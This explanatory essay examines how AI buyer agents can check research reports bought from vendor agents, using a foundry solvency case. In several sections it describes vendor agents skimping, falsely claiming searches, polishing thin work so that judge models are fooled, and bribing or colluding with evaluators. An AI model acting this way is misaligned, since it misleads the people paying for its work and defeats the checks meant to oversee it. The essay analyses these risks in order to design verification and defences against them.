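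The buyer should also prioritize checking claims that could change its decision. One false statement about pledged machines matters more than ten about the foundry's history. The buyer should still choose some claims at random, because a sample of only risky claims overstates how often the vendor is wrong. Sampling claims also won't reveal omissions, such as a loan that the report never mentions.

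### Questions with known answers

The buyer agent can detect omissions by asking about something it already knows. Suppose the foundry once told the manufacturer that it had pledged a casting machine to a bank. The buyer agent asks the vendor for all pledged machines without mentioning this one. If the machine is missing from the answer, the search was incomplete. Unlike a test order for an invented foundry, this question is part of a real order and adds almost nothing to its cost.

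The buyer has to make sure that a careful vendor could find the answer. For each defect they planted, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model found it when reviewing only the relevant files, stopped reporting it once they removed it, and needed all the listed files to find it. A buyer agent could run similar tests on its own question.

Even well-motivated experts misjudge many claims whose answers are known. Huang and colleagues asked specialists to verify claims from AI research reports in their own fields and hid test claims among them. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three further rounds in which they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI checkers. So one missed test question is weak evidence that a vendor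 put in too little effort, especially if the buyer doesn't know how often careful vendors miss it.

### How likely the vendor must be to get caught

A check deters skimping only if it catches the vendor often enough. As with penalties for failed work, the chance of being caught times the loss when caught must be at least as large as the saving from skimping. In the standard example, the saving is 4 points and the loss is the withheld payment of 7. If *q* is the chance of being caught, the condition is

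7*q* ≥ 4, or *q* ≥ 4/7.

The buyer therefore has to catch at least 57% of skimped investigations. If each check detects skimping 71.6% of the time, the buyer has to check 80% of deliveries. Checking less often is enough only if the vendor stands to lose more than one payment, for example because it has posted a bond.

False alarms raise the required rate further. If the buyer wrongly withholds payment from an honest vendor with probability *f*, the condition becomes *q* − *f* ≥ 4/7. Suppose skimping vendors miss a known-answer question 70% of the time and honest vendors miss it 10% of the time. The difference is 60 percentage points, just above the required 57. But at a price of 7 and a cost of 6, the honest vendor would earn only 0.30 points per order and would need to charge about 7.80 to earn its usual point. At the old price, honest vendors would lose money if the buyer withheld payment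 from them more than one time in seven.

The buyer agent must also keep checking even when it expects honest work. Skipping the check would save money, but a vendor that anticipates this will skimp. The principal can avoid this problem by fixing the rate of checks in advance and choosing which orders to check at random. The buyer can threaten to withhold payment only while it still holds the money, which it no longer does once an x402 payment has settled.

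### Second opinions

Buying the same assessment from a second vendor costs about as much as buying the first. Its value depends on whether the two vendors make different mistakes. Suppose each vendor answers a yes-or-no question about the foundry's solvency correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases, they disagree in 32%, and both are wrong in 4%. When they agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time.

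If both vendors run the same model and make exactly the same errors, they always agree, and both are wrong in 20% of cases. The buyer pays for a second answer and learns nothing from it. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases, and about one in seven of the answers they agree on is wrong.

Adding more vendors doesn't solve the problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct answers among *N* voters as

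*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*,

where *p* is each voter's chance of being right and ρ is the correlation between voters. With independent voters, the variance falls toward zero as their number grows. Otherwise, it never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand vendors therefore give the buyer no more information than two independent ones.

Tests have found that language models' errors are strongly correlated, even when the models come from competing developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions with known outcomes, although the models may have seen some of those outcomes during training. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research on more than 300 models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most strongly correlated errors.

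*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

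Choosing vendors whose models come from different developers helps only somewhat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved software reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent. It recommends measuring how correlated the errors are instead of relying on the developers' names.

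Choosing a diverse group of models can modestly reduce wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen for their diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the others.

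A buyer agent could measure how correlated its vendors' errors are by giving them the same questions with known answers. It could also have one vendor work from the foundry's accounts and another from the foundry's record of paying suppliers. Two different models reading the same accounts may both miss a loan that the accounts conceal, but late payments could reveal the trouble. When vendors disagree about a fact, the buyer agent can look it up, which is cheaper than buying a third opinion.

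The buyer can also buy the diagnosis and the work from different vendors. A vendor that earns a fixed fee for advice and cannot take the job has no reason to recommend an unnecessary deep investigation, though it may still save effort on the diagnosis. The second vendor can still skimp on the work, and the separation fails if the same operator secretly owns both vendors. In the foundry example, the second vendor would have to reread many of the same documents, so the arrangement suits cases where the diagnosis is quick, such as noticing that a large parent guarantees the debts.

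### Paying vendors to agree

If the buyer can't verify an answer, it might pay each vendor according to how well its report matches another vendor's. Economists call this *peer prediction*. Suppose half the foundries are in trouble, and each vendor that investigates properly reaches the right verdict 80% of the time, independently of the other. A vendor that finds trouble is 80% sure the foundry is in trouble, so it expects the other vendor to report trouble with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

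A vendor paired with an honest one will match its report 68% of the time by telling the truth, 32% of the time by lying, and 50% of the time by guessing without a proper investigation. Investigating therefore raises the chance of a match by 18 percentage points over guessing, but it costs 4 points more than a light search, so honest work is the vendor's best choice only if agreement pays at least about 22 points more than disagreement. To keep the average payment at 7, the buyer would pay each vendor about 14 points when they agree and collect about 8 from each when they disagree, terms that few vendors are likely to accept.

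Paying for simple agreement also fails when trouble is rare. If only 10% of foundries are in trouble, a vendor that finds signs of trouble still expects the other vendor to report a sound foundry 62% of the time, so it would earn more by hiding what it found. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed that the buyer use each vendor's report to forecast the other's, and pay each vendor for the accuracy of the forecast made from its report. In this example, a report of trouble raises the forecast chance that the other vendor will also report trouble from 26% to 38%, and a report of a sound foundry lowers it to 22%. A vendor that found trouble believes the chance is 38%, so it earns the most on average by reporting trouble.

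To calculate these forecasts, the buyer needs to know how common trouble is and how accurate the vendors are. Drazen Prelec's 2004 *Bayesian truth serum* avoids the need for this information by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The original method requires a large group, so it is unsuitable for a buyer with two vendors.

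These schemes don't guarantee honesty. In the example with equal odds, both vendors could call every foundry sound after a light search. They would always agree and collect 14 points each time, for a profit of 12 instead of the 1 they would earn from honest work. A buyer could counter this by deducting points when reports on different foundries agree, so that vendors who always give the same answer would gain nothing.

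This correction doesn't solve the problem of vendors using the same model. Two copies of a model that skim the same accounts will probably reach the same superficial verdict on each foundry, even if their operators have never met. They may agree more often than two vendors that investigate thoroughly but weigh the evidence differently. Paying for agreement would then reward the skimming that the buyer wants to prevent.

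Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), one model predicts a second model's answer before and after seeing a third model's answer. The change in the prediction shows how informative the third model's answer was, even if no one knows the correct answer. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tries a variant of Prelec's approach on three models' grades, but notes that the similarity of judges' errors limits any method of combining them.

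A prediction market is another way to reward agents for private knowledge. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents received private clues and traded on the answer to a question. The typical market combined the clues well in simple cases but not in harder ones, where agents had to reason about what others knew about one another's knowledge. More capable models did better in the three easier settings. In the hardest one, their prices were close to 50%, while less capable models' prices strongly favored the wrong answer.

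### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

The buyer agent can ask a vendor for the probability that the foundry will fail, wait, and score the forecast against the outcome. This can catch an error that two vendors share, because they can't control whether the foundry survives. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. A vendor that believes the risk is 20% expects an error of 0.16 if it reports 20%, but 0.1825 if it reports 5%, so it does best by reporting what it believes.

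Haque and colleagues scored the research agents' forecasts this way, using different measures. The agents' average errors on company revenue ranged from 19% to 25%, compared with 11% for the professional analysts. Their buy and sell recommendations matched the direction of the share price after six months in 62% to 77% of cases, compared with 53% for the analysts. These differences may be partly luck, because the comparison covered only 25 companies. The agents also wrote some reports after the earnings were public. They were instructed to use only earlier sources, but the underlying models' training data may have included the results.

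A buyer learns little about the quality of a vendor's forecasts from each result when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of foundries fail. A careless vendor forecasts a 5% risk for every foundry, while a careful vendor correctly separates the riskiest fifth, with a 20% chance of failure, from the rest, with a 1.25% chance. The average squared error is 0.042 for the careful vendor and 0.048 for the careless one. The buyer would need nearly 400 forecasts to clearly distinguish a typical difference from chance.

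A buyer agent could learn faster by asking for forecasts of more frequent events, such as whether the foundry will file its accounts on time or what revenue it will report next quarter. The accuracy of these forecasts shows whether the vendor understands the company, though perhaps not whether it looked for hidden loans. The buyer can't score the forecasts until after it has made its decision, but the score can help it choose vendors for later orders or determine a final payment it has held back.

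### Reading before paying

A buyer agent wants to read a finished report before paying for it, but once it has read the report, it has no need to buy it. Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in 1962, and *Raziel* (2018) quotes his observation that information's "value for the purchaser is not known until he knows the information". *Raziel* proposes secure computation, which lets a program evaluate private information without revealing it.

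A buyer agent can also read a report before paying and forget it if it decides not to buy. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) describes a simulated market in which buyer agents answered questions about language models by purchasing passages from 725 research papers. Each vendor's offer included the full passage and a price. The buyer agent narrowed the offers to three, read them, and decided whether to pay. It deleted every passage it rejected and could use only the ones it had bought.

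Buyer agents gave better answers when they could read the passages, rather than only the titles of papers and sections, and when they had more money to spend. But the models did not always shop sensibly. One test offered them two rewordings of the same passage at different prices, so a sensible buyer would take only the cheaper one. Asking the model to write out a debate between one character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money often led to better choices.

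In the simulation, the marketplace made agents forget any information they had not bought, but a real buyer could keep a copy. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) suggest running the buyer agent in trusted hardware, which can prove to the vendor that the agent's program deletes rejected information. They note that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the proposal with a formal model of how to value information that only the seller has seen.

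Even if the agent perfectly forgets what it read, the principal still learns whether it bought the report. If the agent buys only reports that warn of trouble, the principal can infer from a refusal that the vendor considers the foundry sound. To prevent this, the agent would have to decide based on the quality of the evidence, whatever the verdict, and the report's price and length should not reveal the verdict either.

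Reading a solvency assessment also doesn't show what its author overlooked. Inspection before payment helps mainly because it lets the buyer agent trace quotations, sample claims and check that the report mentions the pledged machine it already knows about, while it can still refuse to pay. But if the report is written to order, the vendor has already spent 6 points on the investigation by then, and it loses all of them if the buyer agent mistakes careful work for careless work.

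## Hiring a third party to verify

A buyer agent that cannot judge a solvency report can pay someone else to judge it. A *certifier* tests a vendor agent before anyone buys from it and publishes the result. An *evaluator* examines a single delivery and decides whether to release the payment. An *arbitrator* settles the dispute if the buyer and vendor still disagree.

The certifier, the evaluator and the arbitrator each work with different evidence. The certifier sees what the vendor can do when it knows it is being tested, but not how hard it will work on the foundry report. The evaluator sees the report and any log or documents that come with it, but has to decide before anyone knows whether the foundry will survive. An arbitrator may know whether the foundry survived and can hear both sides, but by then the manufacturer may have lost its prepayment.

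### A solvency report in escrow

An evaluator has the most influence while the payment is still in escrow. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard for this kind of escrow on the Ethereum blockchain, designed for jobs between agents.

The buyer agent opens a job by describing the work, setting a deadline and naming an evaluator. Buyer and vendor agree on a price, say 7 points for a deep investigation of the foundry. The buyer deposits the 7 points in a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The buyer cannot withdraw them before the deadline. When the vendor finishes, it submits a reference to the report, such as a digital fingerprint. The evaluator then either approves the work, which sends the money to the vendor minus any fees, or rejects it, which returns the money to the buyer. If the evaluator has done neither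 by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

These rules specify who decides, but not what the evaluator examines. The blockchain holds only the job description and the reference, so the vendor has to send the report, its log and its source documents separately. The evaluator can attach a fingerprint of its reasons to the verdict, but does not have to. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* forum discussion objected that nobody can compare the records of two evaluators who assess the same type of job.

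The verdict is also all or nothing, and neither side can appeal it. A report with sixty correct claims and one missed loan earns either 7 points or none. Tomašev and colleagues consider such binary contracts suitable for tasks with objective success criteria, but whether an investigation is thorough enough is partly a matter of opinion.

Some of the settings favor the buyer. If the evaluator's software crashes and the deadline passes, a vendor that delivered on time has spent 6 points and gets nothing. The standard also allows the buyer to name itself as evaluator, then read the report, reject it, and keep both the information and the money. The buyer can also attach a program to the job, and that program can block approval until the refund is due. A vendor agent should check these settings before it starts work.

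### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes. But even an evaluator that isn't malicious can be biased by the prospect of being hired again. It gains by rejecting borderline work if buyers choose the evaluator, and by approving such work if vendors insist on evaluators they trust.

The sample code published with the standard also biases the evaluator toward approving work. It lets the operator of the escrow give the evaluator a percentage of the price, but pays this fee only when the evaluator approves the work. An evaluator that reads carefully and rejects a quarter of the reports does more work and earns a quarter less than one that approves everything unread.

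The fee may not cover a real check. Five percent of a $10 report is 50 cents, while checking 22 claims with the cheapest version of the claim-checking agent in *DeepFact* would cost $4.62. When the price is below the cost of the work, someone is usually skipping the work, as the best field experiment on verifiers found.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Plants hired and paid their own auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. On paper the rules were strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its license.

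Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a plant could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements. Auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit, where it was unlikely to attract attention. Independent engineers measured again at the same places and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

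Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
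| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

The reform lowered the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced theirs the most.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one. So the false readings came from the way the plants hired and paid their auditors, not from a lack of skill or a few dishonest firms.

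The experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. With repeat measurements alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. With higher pay alone, auditors could secretly refund money to the plants. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

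A marketplace for agents could copy nearly all of this. It could add a small charge to every order, assign evaluators at random, pay them a fixed fee whatever their verdict, and have someone else repeat a fifth of the evaluations. The repeats would be less conclusive than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chimney again about ten days later, because a second evaluation of a solvency report is only a second opinion. The marketplace could therefore also send evaluators reports with deliberately planted faults and see who approves them.

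In the *ERC-8183* discussion, one team of developers proposed a pool of evaluators for agents' work. Each evaluator puts up a deposit, or *stake*, and loses it if they judge badly. A partly random draw, weighted by stake, picks the evaluator so that the buyer cannot choose a friendly one. The team noted that an evaluator's possible loss must exceed what they could gain from corruption.

In the foundry example, the evaluator needs a large stake to deter it from taking bribes. A vendor that skimped gets 7 points if the evaluator approves its report and nothing otherwise, so it would pay a bribe of up to 7 points. If repeat checks expose one bad approval in five, the stake must exceed 35 points. It must be larger still if the evaluator can take bribes on several jobs before anyone checks the first.

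Drawing evaluators in proportion to their stake also lets a vendor with a large stake judge its own work. Suppose honest evaluators catch 72% of skimped investigations, and a 57% chance of being caught is enough to deter skimping. A vendor that secretly holds a quarter of the stake will draw its own evaluator a quarter of the time. This lowers its chance of being caught to 54%, which makes skimping profitable.

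### Ratings and certificates that sellers pay for

Credit rating agencies assess bonds much as a certifier would assess vendor agents, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared the ratings two agencies gave to the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

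They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of bundled debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades, so the agency apparently had the skill to rate correctly.

Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier without competitors can be honest and still tell buyers very little. Suppose a vendor's report is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 points to a buyer, and each vendor knows the value of its own report. Buyers pay what they expect a report to be worth, and they assume an uncertified vendor's report is worth nothing.

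If the certifier publishes each vendor's exact quality, its most profitable fee is 5 points. Only the better half of vendors will pay that, so it earns 2.5 points per vendor in the market. It can instead give the same certificate to every vendor that pays. A certified report is then worth 5 points on average, so even the worst vendor will pay almost 5. The certifier earns almost twice as much, and buyers learn nothing. If some reports were misleading enough to do harm, the certifier would exclude those vendors and reveal only that the others had passed.

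Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything. A marketplace that sells the only "verified vendor" badge on its own platform has no such competition. A buyer agent should therefore ask what share of applicants fail before relying on the badge at all.

### Certificates that others can check

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes certificates that do not depend on the certifier's reputation. Agents now advertise their skills in a list, and a reliable agent's list looks the same as an incompetent one's. Under the proposal, a certifier runs a public test on the vendor agent and publishes the signed transcript and the test settings in a log that nobody can edit later, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test. The certifier can also post a bond, which goes to a harmed buyer if a rerun shows that the certifier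 inflated the score.

The scheme works if claiming a skill one lacks costs more than it earns. Suppose buyers pay 7 points to vendors they believe capable of a deep investigation and 3 to the rest, so a false claim is worth 4. A capable vendor can earn the certificate for 1 point and will do so, because 7 − 1 is more than 3. An incapable vendor has to pay that 1 point plus an extra cost *c*, for example for many more attempts or a bribe. It will stay honest if 7 − 1 − *c* is less than 3, so *c* must exceed 3. If the certificate cost capable vendors nothing, *c* would have to exceed the full gain of 4.

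The risk of later exposure adds to *c*. If a vendor values next month's income at 90% of this month's, then by Mittal's approximate formula that risk alone deters it from overclaiming only if the chance of exposure is at least 11% each month. Mittal has not tested the scheme on real agents. In a simulation with invented numbers, overclaiming nearly vanished once the cost of sustaining it exceeded the gain.

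Mittal concedes that a vendor and a certifier can still profit from colluding until buyers notice. The log exposes invented results, but not a certifier that picks the tests its client happens to do well on. Some abilities also cannot be tested cheaply in a way that others can repeat, and for those "the trust problem genuinely returns."

That exception covers a lot of research. A second tester can look up the foundry's accounts and court cases but can't verify whether the foundry will survive. Most of what agents buy today seems to be data, so repeatable tests would suit most current purchases, though they would help least with expensive analysis.

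Vendors can study any test that everyone can repeat. To prevent them from preparing answers, a certifier could write a secret test, perhaps about foundries that failed or survived last year, publish a fingerprint of it in advance, and release the test itself after use. The certifier would have to write a new test each time.

Mittal's last safeguard is for buyers to compare a certifier's predictions with their own results. This works quickly for code that either runs or crashes, but slowly for solvency reports on foundries, which rarely fail.

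### AI models as evaluators

People take a long time to judge individual deliveries. In preliminary tests, human annotators needed tens of hours to grade each of the financial reports that Haque and colleagues studied. The prices agents pay are too low to cover that much human work, so the evaluator will usually be another language model.

The best models agree with human experts fairly well. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. With ten pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. *InsightPro* (2026) had three experts and several models score 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.57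 with one another. The exception was soundness, on which everyone agreed least.

A buyer of a solvency report most needs the evaluator to judge whether the report is sound. Agreement of 58% between experts is only slightly better than the 50% expected from two coin tosses, so a vendor's payment could depend heavily on which expert judged its report.

Models are better at comparing reports than at scoring them one at a time. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 picked the better of two reports of similar length 92% of the time, but the best of three only 60%. Models trained to score chat answers picked the better of two at most 68% of the time. The "better" report was the one that other AI models scored higher using a marking guide, with a check by human researchers, so these rates do not measure how well a judge detects the truth.

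An evaluator in escrow usually sees only one report. For comparison, it could buy a light search on the same foundry for 2 points. If the vendor's deep investigation isn't clearly better, either the foundry was a simple case or the vendor did little more than a light search.

Tests with planted faults give worse results. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) took research reports and changed only one passage in each to introduce a known fault. Fourteen models scored both versions. The best, GPT-5.3-Codex, gave the sound report a higher score in 47.5% of cases. Ties counted as failures, so it may often have given both reports the same score rather than preferring the faulty one, but in escrow a tie would still release the payment. A skimped investigation may have more than one fault and be easier to catch. If it were not, such an evaluator would fall short of the 57% needed to deter skimping, even if it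 examined every delivery.

Narrow questions help a verifier judge a report. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a model checked reports against about 300 specific points per topic, such as whether the report explains how two things are related. Its verdicts closely matched human ones, scoring 0.893 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A buyer agent could likewise list points before the vendor starts, such as whether the report names every lender with a claim on the machines. To keep the vendor from writing to the list, the buyer could share only a fingerprint of it until the work is done. But a report can cover every point and still get the facts wrong.

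Reliability also differs between judges. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested four models as judges of humanitarian situation reports. All four matched human labels at least 79% of the time, but after correcting for chance agreement, only Gemini passed the project's threshold of 0.7. It was also more reliable on reports written by professionals than on machine-written ones. A marketplace should therefore test the exact model it plans to use, on the kind of report it will judge.

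### Favoritism and style

An AI judge may favor reports by its own model or a related one. In a medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were probably responding to a familiar writing style.

Other tests found no consistent tendency for AI judges to favor their own or related models' answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favored their own, 9 marked them down, and 3 showed little bias either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked itself down the most. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favoring their own family, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged alone. The studies used different tasks and measures, so a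 marketplace cannot assume that a given judge is biased in either direction.

A more serious reason to use a different model is that a similar one may overlook the same errors as the writer. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may give high marks to GPT-written medical text for this reason. Using a model from another developer helps only somewhat, as the tests of second opinions showed.

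Writing style can mislead a judge model more than a preference for its own model family can. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews highest. A Qwen model rated the same drafts for overall usefulness on a scale like the one used for chess players, and gave the human authors 310 points and GPT-5.2 2,490. It was moderately good at judging whether a review covered the expected papers, but bad at distinguishing sound analysis from plausible errors. A vendor agent can easily exploit this by having a fluent model rewrite a review based on a thin search.

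Some developers combine several judges. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, one team described a trial in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek examined the same delivery. Two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator rejected it. The rule seems to have required all three to approve. If each model wrongly objects to 5% of good reports and their errors are independent, this rule rejects 14% of good reports, which is about enough to eliminate an honest vendor's profit at a price of 7.

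A verifying model that objects to the work should at least have to name the fault. If the fault is a missing source, for example, the vendor could then show the source or accept the verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges by the reasons they give, because a judge can easily flag a document for the wrong reason.

### Two models arguing before a weaker judge

A judge that cannot find a fault itself may recognize it when someone points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method based on this idea, called *debate*. Two capable models argue for opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a weaker model or a person decides who won. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

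In the foundry case, one agent would argue that the report deserves payment, and a second agent would argue that it does not. The second agent might quote a note in the accounts about a loan that the report leaves out. The judge would only have to read that note, not the whole file.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could support their arguments with quotations that software checked against the text. Language-model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help. Human judges reached 88%, up from 60%.

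The advantage was smaller in other settings. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate was better than having one model argue for an answer that might be wrong. But it was clearly better than a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

That condition holds in escrow, where the debaters could read hundreds of pages and the judge would read only the disputed ones. But every question in these experiments had a known correct answer, and the evidence for it was in the story. If the foundry has kept the loan out of its documents, or both debaters overlook it, the objector has nothing to quote. The objector should therefore run on a different model from the vendor's and earn more when it proves a fault.

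### AI arbitrators

Debates and panels of judges give the losing side no way to appeal. In an interview published on October 17, 2026, Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of USDC issuer Circle, outlined a plan to add one. If someone contests an agent's work, AI and human jurors or arbitrators would assess it before a decision on the payment. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reports that the system would use staking and run on Circle's blockchain, Arc, but that Allaire did not describe it as live. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) still called the company's agent sector on Arc "planned."

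Stakes have drawbacks when no one can verify the answer. Kleros, a blockchain court that started in 2018 with human jurors, draws jurors at random, and those who vote against the majority lose part of their stake. This penalty has the same weakness as paying vendors for matching answers, and the weakness is worse if AI jurors run on the same model.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, instead leave judgment to people. Agents can write the market's rules and do the work, but every agent has a human owner who answers for it. Humans decide on penalties, and software freezes suspicious work if the humans are slow to act. This makes someone responsible, but ten hours of a person's time at $50 an hour costs fifty times as much as a disputed $10 report. Human arbitrators are affordable only for large orders, or for a few small disputes that set an example for the rest.

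AI arbitration exists for disputes between companies. In September 2025, the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued entirely in writing, with a human arbitrator reviewing each decision. Systems for disputes between agents are mostly prototypes. In 2026, a participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion described an escrow of this kind as the first in real use that their team knew of. The two AI evaluators on the team's own system were still running on a test network. An evaluator's verdict is final under the standard, so a vendor that loses its payment to a careless evaluator can contest the decision only if it signed a separate agreement with the buyer that says how.

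## Making the vendor pay for bad work

Suppose the evaluator approves the solvency report, the vendor collects its 7 points, and three months later the foundry closes while still holding the manufacturer's prepayment. The manufacturer can try to recover its loss from the vendor. Liability helped buyers more than any other rule in the laboratory, where software enforced it. Outside the laboratory, a buyer has to notice that the report was bad, prove it, and show that it caused a loss, and the vendor has to be able to pay.

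A vendor can escape paying at any of the four steps. Suppose a court would award the buyer the 10 points that a reliable answer was worth. The vendor saves 4 points by skimping on a hard case, so it loses by skimping only if its chance of having to pay is above 40%. If the buyer has an 80% chance of getting past each step, it recovers the 10 points 41% of the time, which is just enough to deter skimping. At 70% per step, it recovers them 24% of the time, and the vendor gains by skimping.

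Even 70% looks optimistic for research. Most skimped reports go unnoticed because the foundry survives. If the foundry fails, the manufacturer has to show what a competent vendor would have found and that this would have led it to cancel the order. If the failure was due to a fire, the loan missing from the report made no difference.

In the model, a liable vendor must solve the problem, but the law usually requires only reasonable care and skill under a contract for professional services, unless the vendor promises a result. Under that standard, a vendor that searched properly but missed a well-hidden loan owes nothing. The buyer has to prove that the work was careless, which requires logs and source documents that vendors have little reason to volunteer. Courts also award the loss the buyer suffered and do not normally add to it to make up for bad reports that nobody discovered.

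### Contracts between programs

An AI agent is not a legal person, so the manufacturer's contract is with the vendor agent's operator. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every U.S. state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract for their owners even if no person reviewed the terms.

The manufacturer is therefore bound by terms that only its buyer agent has seen, including those that protect the vendor. Software companies commonly sell their services "as is", tell customers to verify the output, and cap damages at the fees paid over the past year. Under such a cap, a manufacturer that paid $10 for a report and lost a $200,000 prepayment can recover only $10. American courts generally enforce these caps between businesses, with exceptions for fraud and often for gross negligence. English courts can strike out an exclusion of liability for negligence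 if it is unreasonable. A buyer agent can read every vendor's terms before it orders, which few purchasing managers have time to do. Its principal can also set the lowest cap the agent may accept for important orders.

A vendor's terms usually don't protect it if it lies deliberately, but intent is hard to prove when software does the work. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades in which two programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. By that reasoning, a manufacturer alleging fraud would have to show that the operator knew the agent was claiming searches it had not made.

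### Careless statements

The leading English case on careless advice was about a solvency report. In 1958 the advertising agency Hedley Byrne wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay for the advertising it was about to book. Hedley Byrne's bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller, which replied that Easipower was good for its ordinary business engagements. Easipower failed, and Hedley Byrne lost more than £17,000.

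In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963), the House of Lords held that a person who gives careless information can owe compensation for a purely financial loss, even without a contract, if he took responsibility for the information and could expect the recipient to rely on it. Hedley Byrne still got nothing, because Heller had given the information "without responsibility". A vendor agent's disclaimer can have the same effect.

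American courts often follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business must compensate those who justifiably relied on it. The supplier is liable only to the people it meant to guide and those it knew its customer would pass the information to. Their loss must also come from the kind of transaction the information was for.

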